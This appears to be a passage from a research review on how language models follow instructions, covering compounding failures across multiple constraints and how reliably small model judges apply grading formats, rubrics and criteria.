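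Hewitt and colleagues even improved a base model without training it. They wrote three rules by hand and used them to scale the probability Llama-2 gave each possible next word. One rule made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, one made it less likely to repeat words, and one changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed factors. Together, the rules raised the model's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%.

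These results concern a fairly low standard of instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues treat win rates above about 10% as a sign of reasonable answers, and they call only one of the rule-based model's three printed sample answers good. A model can also give the right kind of answer and still be wrong, so *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures "instructional accuracy", which counts any answer of a type that the instruction allows, separately from correctness. Another problem is that the pretraining data may have contained instructions. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include any, but nobody outside Meta can check this for Llama-2.

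Wei and colleagues' FLAN experiments seem to suggest the opposite. When they removed the instructions from the tuning data and left only inputs and outputs, the model did much worse on new types of task. The results probably differ because many of FLAN's outputs were short labels, which give little idea of how to answer a new request, whereas Hewitt and colleagues trained on full, helpful replies.

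Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put a number on how much has to be added to a model. They define the complexity of a task, given a model θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P using θ ≥ δ }.

The program might contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. No method can find the true minimum length, so the published lengths are upper limits.

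With Olmo3 7B, pretraining made a good score on IFEval possible, and tuning made it easy to reach. Their best score was 26.6% when they started from random parameters and 68.5% when they started from the pretrained model. Reaching 68.5% took a program of about 3 MB, which is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. With the fully tuned model, making the program longer than about 1 KB had hardly any effect.

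Tuning also seems to have added something new. After tuning, SmolLM3, a 3B model, scored 70.5% at best on IFEval, while no program tested got more than 49.6% from the pretrained model. But the tuning data for both models included training examples for IFEval, which could account for part of the gain.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) which instruction it would follow. The best probe scored 0.97 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Predictions from surface features of the prompt scored 17 points lower. The model therefore represents more about the conflict than those features capture, but a probe can't show where that ability came from.

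*Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after tuning. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text but not for the models as a whole. Some models, including Gemma 3, had less information available at the point of answering after tuning than before. Tuning can therefore interfere with a model's use of information it already represents.

Larger models may follow instructions better because they have more for tuning to bring out, but these experiments don't establish that. Hewitt and colleagues used only 7B models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included a 32B version of Olmo3, but it needed a program about as long as the 7B version's, just over 1.25 MB, to reach its best IFEval score.

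### How do small gains compound?

When a prompt contains many constraints, small differences in reliability on each one compound. With eight independent constraints, raising reliability on each from 85% to 95% raises the chance of meeting all eight from 27% to 66%. If larger models are slightly more reliable on each constraint, they would therefore look far better on demanding prompts.

The calculation works only if failures are independent, and Vasileva tested whether they are. The full experiment covered 15 models, 36 types of constraint and about 370,000 checks. With k constraints in the prompt, the average pass rate for a single constraint closely followed

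72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each added constraint therefore cut the rate of passing all of them to about 92% of its previous level. At k = 8, the average was about 41%. So as a prompt grows, there are more constraints to fail, and each becomes harder to meet.

Failures on different constraints were nearly independent. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraints and found an average of 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic both fail if the response has the wrong number of sentences.

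At k = 8, models met all the constraints in 5.7% of responses, about 70 times the 0.08% that the simple calculation (0.41⁸) predicts. Much of the difference comes from averaging over very unequal models. GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of single constraints at k = 8, which gives a 17% chance of passing all eight, while several models had almost no chance. Calculating the chance for each model separately and then averaging gives 1.5%.

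The figure can also be higher if constraints differ in difficulty, but only if easy ones tend to appear in the same prompts. If each prompt drew its constraints independently at random, the average chance of passing them all would still be the average pass rate raised to the eighth power. Vasileva's prompts were not entirely random, because the experiment excluded combinations that no text could satisfy.

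The rest of the gap probably comes from responses that fail all or most constraints at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro often left their answers outside the required markers, which made most constraints fail together and concentrated their passes in the remaining responses. If all of their passes at k = 8 came in fully correct responses, these two models alone would add 2.8 points to the average. Even weak correlations between constraints raise the chance of passing all of them. In a standard statistical model where every pair has a correlation of 0.067, the chance of passing eight constraints at 41% each is about 0.5%, six times the chance if the constraints were independent.

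Vasileva's results support the multiplication but provide little evidence about the effect of size. Only Llama 3.1 70B and 405B allow a comparison within one generation of a family. The larger model passed 62.4% of single constraints at k = 1, against 56.2% for the smaller one. By k = 12 its lead had shrunk from six points to one, whereas compounding would have magnified a steady lead.

### Does it matter which constraints a prompt contains, and in what order?

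As a prompt grows, compliance falls much more for some constraints than for others. In Vasileva's test, compliance with structural constraints, such as an exact number of sentences or paragraphs, fell twice as fast as compliance with constraints on particular words or letters. Across all prompts, models avoided a banned word 89.7% of the time but avoided repeating any word only 28.4% of the time. Compliance tended to fall fastest for rules that a model must track through the whole response. For many of these rules, the response was nearly right, such as 48 words when the prompt asked for 50.

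Asking models to plan first did not help. Checking and revising their answers, or making five attempts, let them handle only one or two more constraints. Five attempts helped about two-fifths as much as they would have if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to fail the same prompts each time. More space to write helped DeepSeek V4 Pro considerably. It had met every constraint less than half the time once a prompt contained three, but with more space this didn't happen until a prompt contained five.

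*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found stronger links between constraints than Vasileva did. It tested seven models on 4,000 marketing and business writing prompts with up to 20 constraints each. For nearly all the models, using required keywords conflicted with meeting a target readability score, probably because the keywords were often complex. For Qwen3 8B, replying in JSON conflicted with opening the response with a special marker (a correlation of −0.53). Vasileva took the median across models and removed incompatible combinations beforehand, so conflicts specific to one model would mostly not show up in those results.

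The two studies also had different results on whether a constraint's position in the list matters. In Vasileva's test, position had almost no effect. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better on those near the end. Their lists were longer, which could make position matter more. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge some of the constraints, and it agreed with two human annotators only 82% and 83% of the time. Neither difference clearly explains the different results.

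Size made little difference in this test. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B scored within six points of each other on all 21 constraints, and the smaller model was slightly ahead on several. The two models come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two open Qwen models, with between 10 and 160 rules at once. By 80 rules, none of them produced a response that followed every rule. If failures were independent, a model would need to follow each rule 99.1% of the time to follow all 80 in half of its responses. At 160 rules, moving the rules between the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's message affected how well four of the models followed them, but some did better with the rules in the system prompt and others with the rules in the user's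 message.

### Does the ability appear suddenly at a certain size?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and hard to predict from the performance of small models. One of their examples was the benefit of instruction tuning in the FLAN work, which Wei had also led. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score answers. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models seemed to improve abruptly with size when only fully correct answers counted, but steadily when partly correct answers earned credit.

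This could happen with instructions through compounding. The table below shows five imaginary models of increasing size, whose scores on single constraints rise ten points at a time.

| Single constraint | Both of two constraints | All of eight constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 49% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 64% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 81% | 43.0% |

With eight constraints, the first two models would look incapable, and the first would probably score zero on a test with only 100 prompts. The ability would seem to appear around the fourth model, even though the models themselves had not changed suddenly.

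Vasileva's data contain a real example of this, though the number of constraints varies instead of model size. Scores for the same responses decline gently when each constraint counts separately but collapse when only complete success counts. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring, but the collapse still matters in practice. A program that needs a reply to be valid JSON and under a length limit can't use one that meets only one of those requirements.

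Scoring can't explain every surprising effect of size. If failures are independent and each constraint is equally hard, a model that does better on single constraints will also do better on all eight, so all-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate or hide an improvement but can't turn it into a decline. Tuning made FLAN's smaller models worse, and larger OPT-IML models did worse than smaller ones on reversed labels. Both tests mostly scored single answers, so compounding over many constraints couldn't have caused either result.

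## Can a small judge follow its grading instructions?

On a simple prompt, nearly all judges with at least 2B parameters can return a verdict in the requested format, while many smaller ones can't. Getting a judge to base its verdict on the stated criteria is harder, and a written rubric has helped a 4B model much more than a 0.6B one. Even a 32B judge often changes its verdict on one criterion because the prompt contains others.

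### Returning a verdict that a program can read

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 general-purpose models as judges. The open models ranged from under 200M parameters to 70B, and the proprietary ones included GPT-4o. Each judge read a chatbot's response and returned one of two labels, such as "harmful" or "not_harmful", with a short explanation. The eight datasets contained 534 items in total, on subjects such as illegal activity, personal information and damage to a company's brand.

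The first test checked only the format of the verdict, not its accuracy. Models with at least 1.5B parameters could generally put the verdict in double brackets or include a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Few models could return only JSON, and results were inconsistent when the verdict had to come at the very end. Biskupski and Kleber chose JSON with other text allowed around it, then dropped every model that produced it in fewer than 90% of its replies. The seven models dropped were a 3B mixture-of-experts model from IBM's Granite family and every model of 1.5B or less except Qwen2.5 1.5B.

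The test was coarse because it had only 15 items. With one reply per item, a model was excluded if it failed more than once. A model that formats 90% of its replies correctly would pass 55% of the time, and one that formats 80% correctly would pass about one time in six. The result also depended on the program that read the replies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes left out closing brackets, and Biskupski and Kleber kept it in the test by making their program more tolerant in the later rounds. The same change might have kept some of the small models in the test.

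Models that returned readable verdicts on an easy prompt sometimes failed to do so on a harder one. Twelve models survived two further rounds of selection, and most of them returned correct JSON about 99% of the time. On one dataset, where each item contained two questions and two answers, the longest prompt commonly cut that rate to between 74% and 85% for models of up to 32B. The proprietary models did not have this problem. Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral NeMo 12B and GPT-4o-mini also answered "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". Llama 3.3 70B was able to write JSON but sometimes returned an unusable reply because it refused to deal with harmful text.

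### Do longer prompts help?

Biskupski and Kleber gave the judges five kinds of prompt. The basic one described the task briefly and asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. The second was a variant that asked for the verdict first. The third added rules, including one that good intentions do not excuse harmful information. The fourth added worked examples to those rules. The fifth told the judge to write its own answer to the user's question, compare it with the chatbot's, and then check its own reasoning.

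Models of 32B or more scored highest with the longer prompts, especially the one with examples, with which GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.96. Most of the smaller open models did better with the basic prompt or the one with rules. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B, which did best with the examples. Worked examples rarely helped the smaller models, but some of these models did best with written rules. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than Biskupski and Kleber's claim that most smaller models can't use additional guidance.

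A judge could also score well with a poor grasp of the task. Biskupski and Kleber read explanations written by three judges and rated up to 98% of those from GPT-4o and QwQ 32B as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, a chatbot had refused to explain how to steal art from museums. Qwen2.5 7B correctly labelled the refusal "not_illegal", but its explanation included the false claim that the chatbot had not completely avoided explaining how to identify valuable pieces.

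Asking a judge to review its own verdict mostly made its results worse. Five of the six models lost accuracy with at least some prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B lost the most. Qwen2.5 7B also made more formatting mistakes, probably because the second prompt contained the entire first prompt. Prometheus 2, a 7B model tuned specifically for judging, gave unexpected results with every custom prompt. Even with its developers' own prompt, it did worse than the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B on all but one dataset. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that it had not learned to give two-label verdicts and relies on reference answers, which most of the items lacked.

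One person labelled all 534 items, so the scores partly measure agreement with that person's reading of the rules. The explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ that counted as insufficient resulted from interpreting the task differently from the annotator. Most of the models also date from 2024, and newer small models follow instructions considerably better.

### When does a rubric help?

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models, Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one response is known to be better. Its four categories are ordinary chat, chat with subtle differences between the responses (Chat Hard), safety, and reasoning. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first response would score exactly 50%.

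The baseline prompt contained only the user's request and the two responses. Other prompts added either a rubric written for that part of the benchmark, a set of three, five or seven worked examples, or a reference answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One more setting used the baseline prompt with the judge in thinking mode. The last column below shows the computation per verdict relative to the baseline, averaged over the four categories.

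| Size | Setting | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Baseline | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6B | Rubric | 71.0 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 51.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.6B | Seven examples | 68.2 | 48.4 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.6B | Reference | 57.1 | 45.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.6B | Thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | Baseline | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 1.0 |
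| 1.7B | Rubric | 87.3 | 49.7 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.7B | Seven examples | 89.3 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 66.1 | 8.1 |
| 1.7B | Reference | 91.6 | 49.6 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | Thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 1.8 |
| 4B | Baseline | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| 4B | Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| 4B | Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| 4B | Reference | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
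| 4B | Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

The rubric made the biggest difference on Safety, where it raised accuracy by 13 points at 1.7B and 11 points at 4B. The 4B judge did better on Safety with the rubric than in thinking mode. Jayarao and colleagues point out that judging safety means applying a policy. Their rubrics describe a correct refusal and penalise refusing a harmless request. A judge could not work out these rules just by thinking for longer. They write that the rubric helped on Safety across model sizes, but in their own figures accuracy fell by four points at 0.6B.

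Averaged over the four categories, the rubric added 0.9 points at 0.6B, 3.6 at 1.7B and 4.9 at 4B. The reference answer lowered the smallest model's score by 1.3 points and raised the larger models' scores by 3.3 and 6.2. In this family, larger models gained more from the rubric and reference answer, which they had to apply to the responses. Thinking mode and the seven examples helped all three sizes about equally, with thinking adding about ten points and the examples a little over four. Combining several verdicts from the same judge tripled the computation for an average gain of less than two points.

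The result for examples seems to contradict Biskupski and Kleber, whose small models rarely benefited from them. The two studies used different tasks and models of different ages. Part of the gain for the smallest model, at 0.6B, may also have come from better formatting. Without examples, 3% to 7% of its verdicts, depending on the category, were in a form the program couldn't read. With seven examples, almost none were unreadable.

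On Reasoning, the rubric raised the 0.6B model's share of unreadable verdicts from 7.5% to 16.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. If the reported accuracy counts unreadable verdicts as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from 56% to 62%, so the rubric may have improved the model's judgments while making it worse at reporting them. On Safety, accuracy fell with the rubric, and under the same assumption it also fell on readable verdicts, from 49% to 47%. The 4B model's share of unreadable verdicts was 3.4% on Reasoning with the rubric and below 1% in every other case.

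Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant information could change the 4B judge's verdicts. For example, when they added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the responses, the judge's consistency was 87% without thinking and 92% with it. When another model padded out the worse response, consistency was 74% without thinking and 83% with it. Thinking also raised the 4B judge's average accuracy in 23 other languages from 76% to 84%.

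### Does the judge apply the criterion?

A judge can return correctly formatted JSON and still grade on a general impression. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could apply a single criterion. Each of its 3,486 cases contains an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion, and the judge decides whether the response meets that criterion. The figures below are for the easier part of the benchmark and use balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

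| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 89.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 89.9 |

Larger judges did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but Qwen3 8B beat Qwen2.5 32B and came within about a point of Llama 3.3 70B. On the harder part, which Pan and colleagues used only for larger judges, GPT-4o fell to 56%.

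The labels came mostly from other models. Four strong judges first assessed each response against its whole list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then assessed the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the case went into the easier part with their verdict as its label. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models decided, and the case went into the harder part only when those two agreed. Human annotators agreed with 85% of 160 sampled labels, so differences of a few points between the best judges may not mean much. The 17-point gap between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B is too large to dismiss for that reason.

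Reversing a criterion is a more direct test of whether a judge uses it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Another small model, Mistral 7B, turned criteria from 1,000 conversations into their opposites, while the responses stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict on only 17% of responses from Gemma and 32% of those from Llama.

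Bagaria and colleagues treat every unchanged verdict as a failure, which is too strict. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend a blood test, and its opposite requires it to advise against one. A response that never mentions blood tests meets neither, so a judge is right to fail it both times. Mistral may also have written some of the opposite criteria badly, although the researchers checked them by hand.

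The second test avoids the logical problem. It kept the criterion the same and had Mistral write two responses, one meant to meet it and one meant to break it. Qwen2.5 7B gave the two responses different verdicts, as expected, in only 38% of 493 cases. Mistral's mistakes in writing the responses would have to be very common to explain all the other cases. The study tested only one judge, so it can't show how much better a larger one would do.

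Judges can also replace the prompt's definition of a criterion with their own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 review, cites research in which models often did this with common criteria. The review also describes models confusing separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, so that a well-written but irrelevant answer might score high for relevance.

### Many criteria in one prompt

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a human rater's overall impression of a person influences the score for each trait. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar effect in model judges, which scored a response about the same on several criteria even when it was objectively weaker on some. To avoid such effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main experiments.

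*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it assesses all the criteria together as when it assesses each one separately. Joint assessment needs only one call to the judge per conversation, while separate assessment needs an average of 11.5 in the paper's HealthBench sample, one for each criterion. A judge that assessed each criterion independently would give it the same verdict whichever others were in the prompt. The paper calls any departure from this "rubric interference".

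The table shows how often a judge gave a criterion the same verdict when assessing it alone as when assessing the criteria together. Exact agreement is harder on ResearchQA (scientific questions) and FLASK (general instructions), which use five-point scales, than on HealthBench, which uses yes/no verdicts.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
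| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Agreement rose with size on HealthBench, but the 32B model had the lowest agreement of the three Qwen3 judges on the other two datasets. Small disagreements on single criteria add up, as failures on single constraints do, so all the verdicts for a HealthBench response matched in only 22% of cases at 8B, 34% at 14B and 36% at 32B. The 14B and 32B figures are practically the same, because the test portion contained about 50 conversations and two percentage points is one conversation.

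Randomness can't explain these changes, since each judge gave the same result at least 98% of the time when it repeated an assessment. Reordering the criteria or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations changed some verdicts. The problem also grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3 32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

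In one example, a response filled a blank with "business ethics management" but cited no source. When Qwen3 14B assessed only factuality, it gave the response three out of five because the idea was accurate but unsupported. When it also had to assess comprehension and readability, it wrote that there was no factual evidence at all and lowered the factuality score to two. Its comprehension score rose from three to four. Interference can therefore make a judge stricter on one criterion and more lenient on another within the same reply.

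Pan and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate when they assessed all the criteria together than when they assessed them one at a time. On a sample of their benchmark, with judges that explained their reasoning first, Qwen2.5 32B scored 77% when it assessed criteria one at a time and 70% when it assessed the whole list. GPT-4.1 scored 82% and 70%. Without explanations, all the scores were lower, but the gaps were about the same size.

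The benchmark probably exaggerates these gaps because it includes only criteria on which judges had disagreed during joint assessment, which selects cases where joint assessment does badly. Many of the labels also came from judges that assessed one criterion at a time, which favours separate assessment. A fairer comparison would use a random sample of criteria with human labels.

The choice of method can also affect how much judges differ. Pan and colleagues had three large models score the same responses from Qwen2.5 7B. The scores ranged from 55% to 80% with joint assessment and no explanations, and from 62% to 74% with separate assessment and explanations.

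### Training a judge to keep criteria apart

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* also proposes a remedy, called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). It uses the judge's own separate assessments as the target for its joint ones, so it needs neither human labels nor a stronger model. Training repeats these steps:

1. The judge assesses a response against the full list of criteria and writes an analysis and a verdict for each.
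2. A program cuts this text into the analysis of each criterion and the remaining text, which contains the verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It computes how probable each token would be if the other criteria weren't there.
4. The training procedure adjusts the judge so that its own token probabilities, computed with the full list in view, move closer to the teacher's.
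5. The teacher then moves very slightly towards the updated judge, keeping 99.9% of its old parameter values and taking 0.1% from the new ones.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve.

L_distill measures the gap between judge and teacher on the analyses. L_preserve measures the gap on the verdicts and formatting, where the teacher also sees the full list. Without L_preserve, within tens of training steps the judge could no longer produce properly structured replies. The procedure also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones, so that the judge learns to ignore both changes.

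On ResearchQA, SARA raised Qwen3 8B's agreement between separate and joint verdicts from 0.77 to 0.91, and the share of responses on which every verdict matched rose from 22% to 59%. The gains on HealthBench were smaller. Agreement rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.90 for the 14B model, while the 32B model did not improve. A 14B judge trained only on ResearchQA also became more consistent on the other two datasets, so what it learned applied beyond ResearchQA's criteria.

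Ordinary tuning can achieve consistency similar to SARA's. When the researchers joined a 14B judge's separate assessments and trained it to reproduce them, agreement on ResearchQA reached 0.91, against 0.90 with SARA. SARA's advantage was that the judge's verdicts stayed closer to those it had given before training.

Greater consistency did not always make a judge more accurate, at least when measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts. On HealthBench, the agreement of Qwen3 8B's joint verdicts with GPT-4.1's fell from 77% to 73% after training. This is probably because the model's separate verdicts were less accurate from the start, at 73% agreement, and SARA moved the joint verdicts towards them. At 14B, the separate verdicts were slightly better than the joint ones, and agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by one point. SARA assumes that a judge is most accurate when it grades one criterion at a time,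 which may not be true for the smallest Qwen3 judge in the study. Seeing related criteria together can sometimes give a judge useful context.

### Prompt detail and recent strong judges

The wording of the grading prompt seems to matter less for the accuracy of the strongest current judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three levels of detail in the prompt. In one task, the judges checked responses to 600 very hard exam questions against the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and changing the level of detail moved it by only 0.4 points.

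More detailed prompts did change the kind of mistake the judges made. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted, compared with 52% with the longest. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. At those rates, it would make 17 wrong passes and four wrong fails with the shortest prompt, and about 11 and ten with the longest. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, but with the shortest prompt it would make the model under test look better than it is.

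The accuracy figure is partly circular because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed on an item. They decided only the remaining 47 items by hand. On those 47, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 37% of the time.

Detailed prompts helped more when the task was subjective. When judges rated the toxicity of sentences, the longest prompt reduced their average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Detail made almost no difference for sentiment, which people agree on more readily. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), an earlier study of older judges such as GPT-4o, found that detailed prompts made scores vary less when the prompt was reworded but barely improved the judges' ability to tell responses apart.

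These results don't show that a small judge can do without detailed instructions. The smallest model of known size in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study had 27B parameters, and a strong judge may have already learned what a detailed prompt would specify.

### Is the problem instruction following or general ability?

When a small judge gives a wrong verdict, it may have failed to follow its instructions or failed to understand the response. Most of the accuracy figures above don't distinguish between these causes. For instance, Jayarao and colleagues' 4B model may have gained more from the rubric than the 0.6B model because it followed the rubric better, or because it was better at recognising the faults the rubric described.

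A better test of whether a judge follows instructions is to compare its verdicts before and after a change to the instructions that shouldn't affect them. If a verdict changes, that points to a problem with how the judge handles instructions. The interference experiments used this method, and larger judges did better on only one of three datasets.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to scoring scales in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They asked judges to score responses on the usual scale, where five means excellent, and then on a reversed scale, where excellent is one. A judge that follows the rubric should give an excellent response five the first time and one the second. Subtracting the reversed score from six converts it to the usual scale.

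Some judges change their scores even when nothing in the prompt changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the normal prompt twice. Their measure is

Δ = A_floor − A_flip,

where A_floor is the share of identical scores from the two normal runs and A_flip is the share of identical scores from the normal and reversed runs. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, which gives a Δ of 0.17. GPT-5.4 had a similar A_flip, 81.9%, but its A_floor was only 86.2%, so its Δ was 0.04. The reversal therefore affected Gemma much more, even though the two judges look alike without the correction.

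In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, Δ exceeded the 0.02 that Kim and colleagues allowed for noise. Qwen3.5 122B did worse than Qwen3.5 27B on four of the five benchmarks, and they take this as a sign that greater size doesn't solve the problem. But the 122B model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 10B parameters per token, compared with 27B for the other model, so it isn't clear which should count as larger. The study included no open judge below 27B. Running the same test on small and large dense models from one family would show more directly whether small judges are worse at following a scale, as distinct from recognising a good response.

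## How much accuracy does a small judge lose, and where?

When judges are given the correct answer, a 4B model is only about two points less accurate than the best 14B model. Without it, small judges approve most wrong answers and fail to notice most violations of instructions, and many open judges several times their size do little better. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how accurate small judges are, mainly because only one supplied the correct answers.

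### Judging with the correct answer supplied

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges with 0.6B to 14B parameters. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the judges, each answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge then read the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and replied "correct" or "incorrect", giving 64,824 verdicts per setting. A program labelled each response by comparing its final answer with the correct one.

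Most judges were tested twice, once with ten tokens, enough for a quick verdict, and once with 8,192 tokens, which let them reason first.

| Judge | Accuracy, quick verdict | Accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.8 | 81.8 |
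| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8 | 83.7 |

In the Qwen3 family, accuracy rises steeply up to 1.7B and is nearly flat from 4B. If each model uses its better setting, going from 0.6B to 1.7B adds 9.6 points, while going from 4B to 14B adds 1.7. Accuracy levels off later in the Llama family, where judges gain five points between 3B and 8B. The best judge was Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, which scored 89.6% with quick verdicts. Phi-4-mini, a 3.8B model in the same family, scored 88.2%.

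Formatting errors explain very little of the lost accuracy. At least 99.8% of the top judges' verdicts were readable, and even Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 43%, gave a readable verdict 94% of the time.

### What would a judge score by always saying "correct"?

A judge that approved every response would be right whenever the response was correct. The two models that wrote the responses solved 95.45% and 82.49% of GSM8K, so such a judge would have 89% accuracy on that dataset. Its accuracy across all eight datasets, weighted by size, would be 68.4%.

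| Dataset | Always "correct" | Qwen3 0.6B, quick | Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Qwen3 14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.0 | 89.2 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K problems) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 65.5 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85.1 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 87.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 80.7 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 87.9 |
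| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 61.4 | 56.5 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 73.0 | 72.8 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 60.2 | 58.6 | 85.5 | 85.9 |
| All verdicts | 68.4 | 67.9 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

With quick verdicts, Qwen3 0.6B scores within 2.5 points of a judge that always answers "correct" on seven of the eight datasets. It probably approved nearly every response. Its 89% on GSM8K is unimpressive given how many of the responses were right.

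The larger judges did much better than a judge that always says "correct", which gets 31.6% of the verdicts wrong. In its better setting, Qwen3 0.6B makes a quarter fewer errors than that baseline, 1.7B makes 56% fewer, 4B makes 61% fewer and 14B makes 67% fewer. So the gains from size still flatten around 4B after allowing for the baseline.

A judge's accuracy can depend more on the subject than on the model's size. When giving quick verdicts, Qwen2.5 7B scored 97.5% on GSM8K but 60.8% on ARC-Easy, where approving every answer would have scored 85%. When it reasoned first, its ARC-Easy score rose to 85.9%. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training focused too heavily on mathematics. Phi-4 and the larger Qwen3 models had a much smaller gap of about ten points between mathematics and general reasoning.

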